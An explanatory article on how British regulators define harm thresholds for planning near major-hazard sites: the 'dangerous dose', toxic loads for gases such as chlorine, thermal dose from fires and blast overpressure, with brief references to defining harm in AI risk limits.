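# Dangerous dose and other harm thresholds compared with injury weighting in major-hazard planning and AI risk criteria

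## What has to be measured when planners limit risk near hazardous sites?

A major-hazard site is a chemical works, fuel depot, pipeline or similar installation that holds enough toxic, flammable or explosive material for one accident to hurt many people. In Britain, homes, schools and shops often stand close to such sites. The law requires operators to run their plants safely and lets local planning authorities (usually the council) control what people build nearby. These authorities take advice from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator. HSE usually bases its advice on the yearly chance that somebody at a given spot suffers a specified harm.

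A numerical risk limit means little unless it specifies the harm being measured. HSE uses a threshold called the "dangerous dose", an exposure that would kill roughly one person in a hundred and injure many more. Some regulators count only deaths, while the rail industry counts each injury as a fraction of a death, based on its severity, and adds everything up. The definition of harm can change which of two sites ranks as riskier. People now writing limits for harm from artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice, with much less experience to draw on.

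### Hazard, risk and chances per million

Engineers distinguish between hazard and risk, which ordinary speech mixes up. A tank of chlorine under pressure is a hazard because it could injure or kill people, however unlikely a leak may be. Risk is the likelihood that the harm happens. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on land use planning and the control of societal risk* (2008), which followed the explosions and fires at a Hertfordshire fuel depot in December 2005, draws the distinction in these terms. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), a guide for the general public, also says that anyone estimating a risk must first define the unwelcome event precisely.

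Planning advice deals with residual risk, the risk left after the operator has taken every reasonably practicable precaution. British law lets an operator stop adding precautions only where the expense would be grossly out of proportion to the risk. When HSE advises planners, it has traditionally assumed that operators obey this rule. Planners therefore only have to decide how many people should live, work or go to school within reach of the accidents that could still happen at a properly run plant.

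Individual risk is the yearly chance that a person at a given place suffers the specified harm. The person is a typical one, such as the resident of an ordinary house, since no analyst can know the habits and health of everyone in a street. In the method described in HSE's 1992 guide, the analyst uses records of how often components and people fail to estimate how often each important kind of failure happens, then estimates how much gas, fuel or radioactive material would escape. Wind and weather determine where it goes. The analyst then works out whether the person is likely to be indoors, what dose would reach them and what that dose would do, and adds up the results for all the significant failures. The definition of harm affects the calculation only when the analyst considers what the dose would do; the earlier steps give the same results whether the limit concerns death, burns or a cough.

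In an invented example, a plant can release toxic gas in two ways. Its pipework leaks about once in 1,000 years, and one leak in 1,000 is both large enough and blown in the right direction to harm people in a nearby street. That adds a risk of 1 in a million per year. Its storage tank bursts about once in 100,000 years, and one burst in five sends the cloud down the same street, which adds another 2 in a million. A resident's total risk is 3 chances per million per year, which HSE shortens to 3 cpm. If a million people each lived with that risk for a year, about three would suffer the harm. For one resident who stays in the same house for fifty years, the chance is about 1 in 6,700.

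HSE compared 1 cpm to the chance of picking one particular grain from a pound of sugar, which holds about a million grains. Its 1992 figures put the yearly chance of death from lightning at 0.1 cpm, from a gas fire or explosion at home at about 1 cpm, and from a traffic accident at about 100 cpm. HSE thought that 100 cpm, or 1 in 10,000 a year, was also the most risk any member of the public should have to tolerate from a large industrial plant.

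All of those are chances of death. The contours that HSE draws around hazardous sites for planners, at 10, 1 and 0.3 cpm, show the chance of a dangerous dose or a similar defined level of harm. Because the two sets of numbers measure different things, comparing them doesn't show that living on the 10 cpm contour is ten times safer than using the roads.

### When many people stand in the same place

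Suppose that 40 people live in the invented street and the council lets a developer build flats for 400 more. Each person's individual risk is still 3 cpm, but a cloud that would have reached 40 people would now reach 440. Societal risk, the likelihood of accidents that harm many people at once, has therefore risen, although nothing inside the works has changed.

Analysts usually draw societal risk as an "FN curve", which plots how often accidents happen against how many people they kill. They can also reduce the curve to one figure, the area beneath it. However, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board noted that the unweighted area is the same for one accident with 100 deaths as for 100 accidents with one death each. The public does not see these as equal, so some analysts give extra weight to the large accidents.

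Like individual risk, the curve needs a definition of a victim. British regulators have most often used Canvey Island, a cluster of oil and chemical installations on the Thames, as a yardstick. According to the Board, the risk that came to be accepted there as just tolerable was 500 deaths at a frequency of once in 5,000 years. HSE attached the same frequency to an accident capable of causing more than 1,500 casualties. Both descriptions may well be right, since casualties include the injured, but neither figure can be worked out from the other. HSE later set its own limit for single sites, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE therefore counts deaths when it limits mass accidents, but counts people past a harm threshold when it advises on houses.

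### How Britain came to control building near hazardous sites

The Factory Inspectorate, a forerunner of HSE, first drew attention in 1967 to the disasters that large chemical plants could cause. In January 1972 the government issued circular 1/72, which asked planning authorities to seek the Inspectorate's advice on applications for hazardous plants. A minister's answer in Hansard (1974) makes clear that the request also covered applications for housing and other development near them. Buncefield shows why nearby development mattered as much as the plants. The depot opened in 1968 with about nine dwellings on its northern edge and a farm to the south. By the early 1980s builders had put up homes, schools and industrial premises within three kilometres to the west.

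A circular became a system because of the explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, north Lincolnshire, on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June 1974. A large cloud of vapour escaped from the plant and exploded, killing 28 workers and injuring 36 more, according to HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*. The BBC's *Flixborough chemical plant disaster 'not forgotten' 50 years on* gives the number of people on site as 72, so about eight escaped unhurt. The main office block was empty for the weekend, and the toll would have been much higher on a working day.

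Nobody outside the site fence died at Flixborough, but *Lee's Loss Prevention in the Process Industries* records that the police casualty bureau listed 53 people there as casualties and that hundreds more had lesser injuries. Planning controls exist to protect the people outside the fence, and a measure that counted only deaths among them would have given the worst British chemical accident of its time a score of zero.

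After the explosion the new Health and Safety Commission set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards to study the safety and siting of such plants (Hansard, 1975). The committee reported in 1976, 1979 and 1982, and endorsed the arrangement by which planners consult the safety regulator. It accepted that Britain could not keep all the land around hazardous sites empty, but said the aim should always be "to reduce the number of people at risk" and that planners would be wise to avoid a substantial growth in population near an existing plant. These principles are still the basis of HSE's policy, according to its *About land use planning*. Under these principles, planners count the people at risk, but the kind of harm is left undefined.

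HSE cannot refuse planning permission. It tells the planning authority whether it advises against a development, and the authority weighs that advice against local needs and makes the decision. In rare cases in England and Wales, HSE can ask a government minister to decide instead.

### One release, many outcomes

Early on 6 January 2005, a freight train hit a parked train at Graniteville, South Carolina, and punctured a tank car of chlorine beside a textile mill where about 180 people were on the night shift. Nine people died and another 71 were admitted to hospital. *The Immediate Pulmonary Disease Pattern following Exposure to High Concentrations of Chlorine* reports that 23 of those admitted needed mechanical ventilators and 48 needed other acute care. *Respiratory symptoms and lung function 8–10 months after community exposure to chlorine* (Clark, Chanda and colleagues, 2013) reports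 that emergency departments treated and released at least 529 more people, and puts the known casualties at 1,384. More than 5,000 residents had to leave their homes, so the casualty figures leave out most of the people evacuated.

Eight to ten months after the crash, Clark and colleagues examined 259 people who had been within a mile of it. Of the 220 who gave usable results on a breathing test, about two thirds fell below the normal range on at least one measure, and 65 of those had reported no lasting breathing trouble. The two-thirds figure should not be applied to the whole town, because the people screened had come forward through a telephone hotline, they were older on average than those who got medical care in the first week, and 18% of them already had chronic lung disease before the accident. Still, a limit that depends on counting injuries is harder to apply when some people don't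 notice they have been injured.

The death toll, nine, is the only figure that is the same in all these accounts. The number in hospital is 71 or 72. The number who sought help ranges from 525 emergency visits to more than 840 people seeking medical attention, the figure in *Engaging a Chemical Disaster Community* (Abara, Wilson and colleagues, 2014). These differences need not be mistakes, because an emergency visit, a person treated and a "known casualty" are different units, and anyone counting injuries has to choose one.

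### Why the same cloud does different things to different people

Part of the spread comes from dose, which combines how intense an exposure is with how long it lasts. For methyl isocyanate, the gas that escaped at Bhopal in India in 1984, 150 parts per million for 5 minutes does about as much harm as 25 parts per million for 30 minutes, according to HSE's *Assessment of the Dangerous Toxic Load (DTL) for Specified Level of Toxicity*, which relies mainly on animal data. Concentration multiplied by minutes is 750 in both cases. With sulphur dioxide, however, a short, strong exposure does more damage than a long, weak one with the same product. Harm from heat also depends on intensity and time together, whereas for blast HSE looks at the rise in air pressure.

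Neighbours can receive quite different doses from one release. The concentration varies within a toxic cloud, and a person indoors with the windows closed breathes in less of it, at least for a while, than a person in the garden.

People also respond differently to the same dose of chlorine. Some will cough, some will need hospital treatment and a few may die, often because their lungs were already weak. HSE regards children, the elderly and the sick as especially vulnerable, but nobody can predict how a particular person will respond. Analysts can instead estimate, with a good deal of uncertainty, the share of a population that a given dose would kill or injure.

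That share is an average, so it can hide large differences in risk between people. Suppose that a dose kills 1% of a crowd. Everyone may have run a 1% chance of dying, or one person in twenty may have been frail and run a 20% chance while the rest were in no danger of dying. In a 1989 paper that the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reprinted in part, HSE itself doubted whether an average individual risk of death had any real meaning when the risks to particular people differed so widely.

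### Four ways to define the harm

A limit has to turn all this into something countable. There are four main ways to do it:

1. Count deaths only, and let them stand for everything else.
2. Count everyone whose exposure passes one harm threshold, as HSE does with the dangerous dose, and make no distinction among the people above it.
3. Set separate limits for injury and for death, and require an activity to meet both.
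4. Give each grade of injury a fixed fraction of a death and limit the sum.

Counting deaths is common because it is simple and makes comparison easy. HSE did it throughout its 1992 guide but warned readers about the drawbacks. The release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy in 1976 killed nobody, as far as anyone knows, but it may have damaged many people's health. Deaths also differ, since HSE estimated that a fatal accident typically takes about 35 years of life and a cancer caused by radiation about 15. HSE noted that an analyst could allow for this by counting the cancer death as 15/35, or 0.43, of the accidental one, which means weighting harms even when only deaths are counted.

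The guide also describes how such a sum works in general. The analyst lists every kind of outcome with its probability, multiplies each probability by a weight for the outcome's importance and adds the results to get a total "detriment". HSE preferred to keep the full list and use the total as a supplement. Such a list suits a public debate about nuclear power, but it is less useful to a planning officer who must give a yes-or-no answer on one application for a row of houses. HSE therefore settled on a threshold for planning decisions.

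## What is a dangerous dose, and why did HSE prefer it to the risk of death?

A dangerous dose is an amount of toxic gas, heat or blast that would have four effects on an ordinary group of people. HSE has worded these effects in more than one way. The older wording below comes from its 1989 discussion document on risk criteria for land-use planning, part of which the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board reprinted. The newer wording comes from HSE's current planning page.

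| 1989 document | Current planning page |
|---|---|
| Severe distress to almost everyone | Severe distress to all |
| A substantial fraction need medical attention | A substantial number need medical attention |
| Some people have serious injuries and need prolonged treatment | Some need hospital treatment |
| Any highly susceptible people might die | Some people, about 1%, die |

The first three rows differ only slightly, but the difference in the last row matters more. In 1989 HSE gave no number and said the people who might die were the highly susceptible, so a crowd without any such people might have no deaths. The current wording gives a number and doesn't mention susceptibility. Both versions have long been in use. *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning*, by Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001), used "about 1%", while *HSE's Land Use Planning Advice to Local Planning Authorities*,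 by their HSE colleague McCullough (2001), still referred to highly susceptible people who might die. HSE's toxicology page also keeps the older form.

That page also suggests where the 1% came from. HSE's toxicologists took the four effects to describe conditions "just on the verge of causing a low percentage of deaths", and they used the conditions that kill about 1% of test animals to represent them. They needed a number to work with, and that number seems to have become part of the definition.

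Both wordings describe effects across a group, not a grade of injury. A doctor can examine one casualty and decide whether the injury is serious, but nobody can recognise a dangerous dose from one casualty. Suppose 200 people stand in a cloud that gives each of them exactly a dangerous dose. Nearly all are in severe distress, many need a doctor, some go to hospital and about two die. All 200 have received a dangerous dose, including anyone who feels well again by the evening.

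HSE counts everyone whose exposure reaches or exceeds the threshold, so its documents refer to a "dangerous dose or worse". To calculate the risk at a house, the analyst therefore needs only the likelihood that the dose there will reach the threshold. To calculate a risk of death, the analyst would have to multiply the likelihood of each dose by the share of people it would kill. The threshold replaces that share with zero below the dangerous dose and one at or above it.

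Suppose an accident happens once in 100,000 years and has a one-in-ten chance of sending gas over a particular house. If the gas always reaches the threshold there, the accident adds 1 cpm to the risk of a dangerous dose, whether the gas would kill one person in a hundred or half of them. The average risk of death would be 0.01 cpm in the first case and 0.5 cpm in the second.

### From a safe distance to a yearly chance

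HSE originally based its advice on distance rather than a yearly chance of harm. Under what it called the "protection" approach, its staff chose the worst fire, explosion or toxic release that a site could foreseeably produce and set the separation distance at the farthest point where people would still receive a dangerous dose. According to the Buncefield Board, the aim was a high degree of protection against the smaller, more likely accidents and worthwhile protection against the rare large ones. Staff used likelihood only to judge which accidents to consider.

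For example, in 2001 HSE assumed that the worst event at the Buncefield depot would be the sudden failure of the largest petrol tank, with fuel surging over the retaining wall and burning in a pool outside it. This gave a consultation distance of 185 metres, within which planners must ask for HSE's advice. Neither HSE nor the industry thought a large explosion of petrol vapour was reasonably foreseeable, but one happened at the depot in December 2005. HSE then extended the distances around such depots to cover the area of damage seen at Buncefield. A calculation of yearly risk would probably have left out the explosion too, because it also starts from a list of foreseeable accidents.

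Toxic gas gave HSE a different reason to move away from fixed distances. In the mid-1980s, the HSE analysts Pape and Nussey explained in *A Basic Approach for the Analysis of Risks from Major Toxic Hazards* that a toxic cloud can harm people several kilometres away, that wind and weather decide where it goes, and that people may have time to get indoors. A circle around a chlorine tank at the greatest distance the gas could reach would cover a lot of land, most of which the gas would miss in any one accident. Pape and Nussey therefore calculated the yearly chance that a person at each distance would receive a threshold dose.

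The threshold Pape and Nussey used for chlorine was a forerunner of the dangerous dose. It came from earlier work by a chemist named Dicken and was called the "Fatal" dose, although they noted that it "may not always be fatal". They expected all the survivors to need hospital treatment.

They also tested how much the choice of threshold mattered. At their hypothetical chlorine plant, the risk of receiving the "Fatal" dose fell to a given low level at 750 metres. When they substituted a much larger dose, one that might kill half of a group of healthy people, the risk fell to the same level at 300 metres. The longer radius encloses more than six times as much land. Assuming that residents never went outdoors had very little effect by comparison.

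HSE kept the protection approach for some hazards. At a small depot for liquefied petroleum gas (LPG), the dominant accident can be a jet of flame heating the storage tank, which may burst within about 15 minutes and produce a fireball. Carter and colleagues explained that HSE might base all its contours for such a site on how far that event alone would reach. McCullough wrote that the inner zone around a pipeline was often the radius of the fireball, because data on how often pipes fail could be too uncertain. *Illustrative model of a risk based land use planning system* (2008), which the engineering consultancy DNV prepared for the Buncefield Board, still describes the British system as a combination of the two approaches. A line on a planner's map may therefore mark either a yearly chance of a dangerous dose or how far the heat of one fireball would reach.

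### HSE's argument against using the risk of death

Once HSE was calculating yearly chances, the chance of death was the obvious choice. Pape and Nussey wanted absolute figures partly so that planners could compare an industrial risk with other risks in life, and most statistics on those risks count deaths. *Criteria for Use in the Assessment and Control of Major Hazards*, written at about the same time by two consultants, Helsby and White, defined the risk to a member of the public as a yearly chance of death and treated one in a million as acceptable. To keep their worked example simple, Helsby and White assumed that everyone at a certain distance had the same one-in-ten chance of dying if the accident happened.

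HSE's first objection to using the risk of death, in 1989, was that society is also concerned about serious injury. Flixborough supports this, since it killed nobody outside the fence but injured at least 53 people there. But the objection equally supports a separate limit on injuries or a weighted sum of deaths and injuries. The dangerous dose only partly accounts for injury, because a smaller dose that put people in hospital but killed nobody would not be counted. When Pape and Nussey tried a milder threshold for chlorine, the "Distress" dose, the calculated risk rose substantially, particularly more than 200 metres from the plant.

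HSE also concluded that analysts cannot calculate a particular person's risk of death, because nobody can tell beforehand whose lungs are weak or who will be standing where the gas is more concentrated.

That is true, but a planning authority doesn't need to know it. A council considering a dozen new houses doesn't know who will live in them, and HSE's own method assumes a typical resident. The same difficulty applies to injury, since nobody can predict which residents will end up in hospital. HSE acknowledged that analysts can still use formulas called probits to estimate the share of a population that a dose would kill. Under the Health and Safety Authority's *Guidance on technical land-use planning advice* (2026), a consultation draft, Irish officials would use probits to draw contours at 10, 1 and 0.1 cpm, each showing the chance of death for a person who is always at that spot. A regulator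 can therefore calculate a risk of death and base planning advice on it.

HSE's stronger point was its doubt about averages, which can hide very different risks to different people. That doubt applies as much to the "about 1%" in the current definition of a dangerous dose as to Helsby and White's one-in-ten chance of death.

An analyst could try to avoid using averages by calculating the risk to the most vulnerable person. HSE rejected this because susceptibility has no obvious limit. Someone with severe breathing problems, for example, may be extremely sensitive to chlorine. This is a good reason, but it also creates a problem for the 1989 definition. If susceptibility has no limit, some highly susceptible person might die from a dose much smaller than the dangerous dose, so the clause about highly susceptible people can't determine how large a dangerous dose is. Either the other three effects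 or a number such as 1% must determine it.

### Where the problem of susceptibility went

HSE claimed only that a criterion other than death would avoid "some of these problems". One problem it avoids is that people differ in how vulnerable they are to a gas. The chance of a dangerous dose at a house depends on how strong the gas is there and how long it stays, not on the residents' health. If an athlete and a man with severe asthma live next door to each other and keep the same hours, they have practically the same chance of receiving a dangerous dose. That figure is correct for both of them, whereas an average risk of death might be correct for neither. The drawback is that the figure doesn't reflect how much more likely the man with asthma is to die from the dose.

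Whoever defines the threshold must therefore still account for differences in susceptibility, by deciding what share of a mixed population the dose would kill. For blast, HSE has used two dangerous doses, a lower one for vulnerable populations and a higher one for normal populations.

Susceptibility also affects how HSE decides how much risk is too much. McCullough, who was giving his own views and not a definitive statement of HSE policy, assumed that most people regard a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as trivial. He thought that a dangerous dose would probably kill highly vulnerable people, so their chance of receiving one is nearly the same as their chance of dying. He gave this as the reason HSE set its outermost boundary lower, at about a third of one in a million. Similarly, he said that HSE treated 25 people as a substantial number for a new development because a group that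 size could reasonably be expected to include at least one highly vulnerable person. In effect, both rules depend on a judgement about the risk of death to the most vulnerable, which HSE had said in 1989 it could not determine precisely.

The numbers are also slightly inconsistent. One person in 25 is 4%, so if a dangerous dose would probably kill that person, it should kill more than 2% of an ordinary crowd, not 1%. If only 1% of people were highly vulnerable, a group of 25 would include one only about 22% of the time. The discrepancy is small for this kind of work, since Pape and Nussey thought their estimates of absolute risk were accurate to within a factor of about three at best. Still, it suggests that HSE had no fixed idea of how many people are "highly susceptible".

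HSE also has a more practical reason for liking its four effects: people who aren't scientists can understand them fairly easily. A councillor can picture a street where everyone is in distress and some people are on their way to hospital, but would get much less from a probit. The broad wording also suits the evidence, because toxicologists rarely have data good enough to predict precisely what each dose would do. However, the four effects are harder to compare with other risks than a chance of death is.

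By 2001 HSE was also considering a higher threshold, the "significant likelihood of death", at which about half of the people exposed would die. McCullough gave two reasons for preferring the dangerous dose: society's concern about serious injury, and the difficulty of calculating a risk of death when people's vulnerability varies so much. The concern about injury does favour the dangerous dose, which takes in many more of the injured, but the variation in vulnerability doesn't favour either threshold, because both depend on the share of people that a dose would kill. The dangerous dose is also harder to measure. Routine toxicity tests use groups of five or ten rats or mice, which is enough to find a concentration that kills half of them, but a toxicologist would need at least 100 animals to observe a death rate of 1%.

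## How is the threshold set for toxic gas, heat and blast?

Because few animals are tested, HSE's toxicologists start with the conditions that killed half a group of rats or mice and estimate the milder conditions that would kill about one in a hundred. For heat, analysts rely more on what happened to people in past fires, and for blast they use wartime data. The same four effects define the dangerous dose for all three hazards, but the units and evidence differ.

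### From animal tests to a toxic load

For toxic gas, HSE calls the dangerous dose the Specified Level of Toxicity, or SLOT. Records of chemical accidents rarely help in setting it, because even when doctors describe injuries of about the right severity, usually nobody knows how much gas the casualties breathed or for how long. HSE therefore relies heavily on animal data, although directly relevant animal data are usually scarce too.

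The toxicologists look for studies in which animals breathed the gas once, for up to four hours. Real exposures cover a similar range, since wind may carry a cloud past in minutes, but in some weather people could be in it for hours. The toxicologists use data from the most sensitive species tested, unless they have good reason to think that species inappropriate.

Next they estimate the concentration that would kill about 1% of the animals in the time the test lasted. If the experimenters recorded deaths at enough doses, the toxicologists can fit a probit or estimate the figure by judgement. If not, they take the LC50, the concentration that killed half the animals, and divide it by four.

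This gives a concentration for only one exposure time. To cover other times, HSE uses the toxic load, cⁿt, where c is the concentration and t is the exposure time in minutes. Any two exposures with the same load should do the same harm. The toxicologists find n by comparing LC50s for several exposure times, preferably from a single study. If the rule holds, a graph of log time against log concentration is a straight line with steepness n. If they have no data for n, they usually assume it is 1.

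For sulphur dioxide, HSE's *Indicative human vulnerability to the hazardous agents present offshore*, a guide for inspectors of oil and gas installations, gives 1,576 parts per million (ppm) as the concentration that would kill half of a group in 30 minutes. A quarter of that is 394 ppm, which is exactly the 30-minute SLOT concentration on HSE's toxicology page, so HSE very probably divided by four here. With n equal to 2, the toxic load is 394 × 394 × 30, or about 4.66 million. Dividing the load by five and taking the square root gives 965 ppm, the concentration that would do the same harm in five minutes.

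HSE can repeat the procedure for other levels of harm, mainly the significant likelihood of death (SLOD), at which half of the people exposed would die. The gap between SLOT and SLOD varies from gas to gas, which affects how many deaths there could be among the people counted as reaching SLOT.

### What the exponent does

For chlorine, n is 2 and HSE sets the SLOT at 108,000 ppm²·min. Exposure to about 104 ppm reaches that load in 10 minutes, and exposure to 60 ppm reaches it in 30. The SLOD is 484,000 ppm²·min, which is reached at 220 ppm in 10 minutes or at 127 ppm in 30.

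Methyl isocyanate has an n of 1 and a SLOT of 750 ppm·min, which isn't directly comparable with chlorine's 108,000 because the units differ. Comparing the threshold concentrations instead gives a result that depends on exposure time. Over five minutes the two gases are about equally dangerous, with thresholds of 147 ppm for chlorine and 150 ppm for methyl isocyanate. Over two hours the thresholds are 30 ppm and 6 ppm, so methyl isocyanate is five times as dangerous.

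Doubling the concentration of methyl isocyanate halves the time a person can stay in it before reaching the SLOT. The same doubling cuts the time to a quarter for chlorine and to a sixteenth for hydrogen sulphide, which has an n of 4. HSE gives carbon dioxide an n of 8, so concentration matters far more than time. A person reaches the SLOT in five minutes in air containing 8.6% carbon dioxide, and in an hour at 6.3%.

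The concentration in a real cloud changes as it passes, so an analyst has to calculate the load for each short interval and add the results. Averaging the concentration first underestimates the load whenever n is more than 1. If a resident breathes 100 ppm of chlorine for 5 minutes and then 20 ppm for 25 minutes, the two loads are 50,000 and 10,000, which together make a little over half the SLOT. The average concentration over the half hour is 33 ppm, which gives a load of only about 33,000, more than two fifths below the correct total.

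For people indoors, HSE also allows for the rate at which outside air enters the house, measured in air changes per hour. Suppose a chlorine cloud surrounds a house for 30 minutes and the house has two air changes an hour. If the gas mixes evenly as it leaks in, the concentration outside has to be about 146 ppm for someone indoors to receive the SLOT, compared with 60 ppm for someone outside. That assumes the resident goes out into clean air as soon as the cloud has passed. If they stay in with the windows shut, about 99 ppm outdoors is enough, because they keep breathing the gas trapped inside.

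### How far the toxic loads can be trusted

HSE acknowledges that people may not respond as animals do, that relevant data are often missing, and that some of the studies are of poor or unknown quality. It often has to assume that n is 1, and it isn't certain that the cⁿt rule works for every substance. HSE still thinks its method is probably the best possible with the available data.

The assumption about n can have a large effect on the threshold. HSE publishes toxic loads for about 220 substances, and n is 1 for all but 16 of them. Some of those values of 1 must come from experiments rather than the default, but HSE's table doesn't show which. Consider a gas that toxicologists have tested only for four hours, with a SLOT concentration of 10 ppm over that time. If n is 1, people could breathe 240 ppm for ten minutes before reaching the SLOT. If n is really 2, the figure is 49 ppm. The default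 would then set the ten-minute threshold almost five times too high, making a short release look less dangerous than it is. For exposures longer than the original test, the default would make the threshold too strict.

Dividing the LC50 by four is probably cautious. HSE evidently did not use that rule for chlorine, where the concentration that would kill half of a group is only 2.1 times the SLOT concentration. The ratio is 2.2 for methyl isocyanate and about 1.7 for ammonia. Dividing by four would give lower, stricter thresholds for all three, although three gases are too few to show what is typical of the whole table.

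HSE has no acute toxicity data for some substances. It may use the figures for a chemical with a similar structure, as it does when it assesses several nickel compounds as nickel subsulphide. HSE describes this approach as uncertain and heavily dependent on professional judgement. Alternatively, it may use an "exemplar", usually one of the most toxic substances it has already assessed, with similar physical properties.

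One way to see how much all this matters is to compare HSE's figures for chlorine with another regulator's. In its 2026 draft, the Irish Health and Safety Authority uses this probit, with C in ppm and t in minutes:

Probit = −11.4535 + 1.93 ln(C^1.04 × t)

A probit of 2.67 corresponds to 1% deaths and a probit of 5 to 50%. The important difference is the exponent, which is 1.04 in the Irish formula and 2 in HSE's. The table compares the concentrations that the two regulators associate with about 1% deaths. The last column applies the Irish formula to HSE's SLOT.

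| Exposure to chlorine | HSE's SLOT | Irish level for 1% deaths | Deaths at HSE's SLOT by the Irish formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 147 ppm | 242 ppm | 0.04% |
| 15 minutes | 85 ppm | 84 ppm | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 60 ppm | 43 ppm | 5% |
| 60 minutes | 42 ppm | 22 ppm | 15% |

The two regulators agree almost exactly on chlorine for a 15-minute exposure. For a one-hour exposure, the Irish formula gives about one death in seven at a dose that HSE associates with one in a hundred. Chlorine is one of the most common hazards in this field and should be one of the easier gases to get right. The disagreement gives some idea of how uncertain the 1% figure is, though the Irish formula isn't necessarily the better one. The difference comes mainly from the exponent n, which toxicologists can measure only by repeating a test at several exposure times.

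### Heat from fires

A person standing near a large fire can suffer fatal burns without touching the flames, because the fire radiates heat. Engineers measure this heat flux in kilowatts per square metre (kW/m²). UKOPA's *Gasoline pipelines* (2019), a briefing note from the association of Britain's onshore pipeline operators, gives the formula for the thermal dose unit (tdu), where I is the heat flux and t is the time in seconds:

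Dose in tdu = I^(4/3) × t

Exposure to 10 kW/m² for half a minute does more harm than 5 kW/m² for a minute, although the total heat is the same, partly because the skin has less time to carry the heat away. The power of 4/3 accounts for this by making the dose rise about 2.5 times when the heat flux doubles, whereas a power of 1 would only double it. Researchers chose 4/3 because it fitted the effects of serious accidents on people, not because it follows from a law of physics.

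According to UKOPA, HSE uses 1,000 tdu as the dangerous dose for people outdoors and 1,800 tdu as the SLOD. HSE's offshore guide doesn't state its heat limits in dose units, but it gives the times after which deaths would begin and after which about half of a group would die. Converting them gives these doses:

| Heat flux | Deaths begin | Half die |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 kW/m² | 32 seconds (930 tdu) | 1 minute (1,740 tdu) |
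| 6 kW/m² | 90 seconds (980 tdu) | 3 minutes (1,960 tdu) |
| 4 kW/m² | 160 seconds (1,020 tdu) | 5 minutes (1,900 tdu) |

Each column stays close to one value, roughly 1,000 tdu for the first deaths and a little under 2,000 tdu for the death of half the people exposed. HSE's figures are therefore consistent with each other, but they aren't independent evidence for the formula, since HSE may well have used it to produce them.

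The figure for the heat dose that kills half of a group has some separate support. The review behind HSE's *Human Vulnerability to Thermal Radiation Offshore* (2004) examined the existing heat criteria and the science behind them, and found that most of the criteria left out several factors critical to injuries on offshore installations. After allowing for these factors, it put the dose that kills half at 2,000 tdu. It did not recommend a probit, partly because the curve relating dose to harm was too uncertain, and concentrated on the doses for 1–5%, 50% and 100% deaths.

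The difference between 1,800 and 2,000 tdu is equivalent to only about 8% in heat flux. The Health and Safety Authority is also close to HSE at the lower end. It uses a formula that Eisenberg and colleagues published in 1975, which gives 1% deaths at 8.02 kW/m² for 60 seconds, or about 960 tdu. At the upper end it gives 50% deaths at about 2,400 tdu, a third more than HSE's planning figure. Even so, the regulators differ much less over heat than over an hour's exposure to chlorine.

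The dose unit doesn't work for weak heat. Strong sunshine is about 1 kW/m², so by the formula a person would receive a dangerous dose after 17 minutes in it. HSE's offshore guide lists 1.6 kW/m² for ten minutes, or about 1,120 tdu, as an exposure that a worker can survive and still be able to escape. The guide also gives 6 kW/m² for a minute and a half both as a survivable exposure, with a negligible chance of death, and as the point where deaths begin, so the onset of death is evidently a rough boundary.

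### People who can't run, and fires that leave no time to

Heat dose builds up over seconds, so the calculation depends on how quickly people can get away. UKOPA assumes an ordinary person runs at 2.5 metres per second towards shelter 75 metres away. It adds up the dose for each metre of the run and assumes the person dies if the total passes 1,800 thermal dose units (tdu).

For vulnerable people, UKOPA instead assumes death at 1,000 tdu and a speed of 1 metre per second. If the heat stayed at 12.5 kW/m² all the way, the faster person would receive about 870 tdu and survive, while the slower one would receive about 2,180 tdu. In reality the heat would fall as they moved away from the fire, but the slower person would still receive two and a half times the dose over the same path. In this example, the difference in speed matters more than the difference in lethal dose.

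Therefore, HSE takes 1,000 tdu as the dose at which about 1% of a general population would die, whereas UKOPA takes it as the dose at which any vulnerable person would die. Both can be right only if about one person in a hundred is vulnerable, which is fewer than the one in 25 suggested by McCullough's explanation of HSE's rule on small developments.

People indoors need separate assumptions. UKOPA assumes that everyone in a building dies if a pool of burning petrol engulfs it, and that people in buildings close to the fire go outside and try to escape. For long-lasting fires, the Health and Safety Authority assumes that above 25.6 kW/m² the building quickly catches fire and everyone inside dies. Below 12.7 kW/m², it assumes that the building protects everyone inside. Between those limits, it assumes that people have gone outside and face the same risk as anyone else there.

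Thermal dose covers only radiated heat. At the Hickson & Welch chemical factory in Castleford, Yorkshire, on 21 September 1992, a jet of flame cut through a lightly built control building and killed four people. It then set fire to the main offices 55 metres away, where a fifth person died from breathing smoke. A calculation of the radiant dose in the open would have missed both causes of death. Gakhar, in *Assessing Risks to Occupants of Existing Buildings on Chemical Plants*, described the accident as a warning about where companies put their buildings.

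A flash fire happens when a drifting cloud of flammable vapour ignites and burns through very quickly. HSE marks its edge by the concentration of vapour rather than by thermal dose. *Modelling flammable chemical major hazards using the DRIFT 3 dispersion model*, by Chaplin, Cruse and colleagues (2017), most of them HSE staff, puts the edge at the lower flammability limit, the weakest mixture of vapour and air that will burn. The Health and Safety Authority uses the same boundary and assumes that the fire kills everyone outdoors and 10% of people indoors within it, and nobody beyond it. The assumed death rate outdoors therefore jumps from zero to 100% at the boundary, without passing through the 1% that defines a dangerous dose.

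The distance to that edge depends heavily on the model. For a ruptured ethylene pipeline on a still night, HSE's old program put the edge at 780 metres and its new one at 362 metres. Chaplin and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the old program's poor handling of light winds and partly to its failure to model the initial jet of gas, which mixes rapidly with air. For a burst tank of liquefied natural gas, the new program gave distances from 718 to 7,770 metres, depending on the weather and whether the soil was dry or wet, so HSE could have misplaced the boundary by several kilometres even with a perfect harm threshold.

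### Blast

HSE's blast thresholds are usually quoted as an overpressure of 140 millibars (mbar) for a normal population and 70 mbar for a vulnerable one. Both are well below the pressures that kill people in the open. HSE's offshore guide treats 210 mbar as survivable. It puts the first outdoor deaths at 250 to 350 mbar and the pressure that kills about half at 500 mbar.

The thresholds are lower because buildings can collapse at pressures the human body can withstand. Gakhar wrote that a person can withstand 350 mbar or more before damage to the lungs or other organs becomes likely, although the blast may knock them over or hit them with debris. Many offices on chemical plants can collapse at 140 mbar or less. People may therefore be in more danger indoors than outside during an explosion, even though they tend to feel safer indoors.

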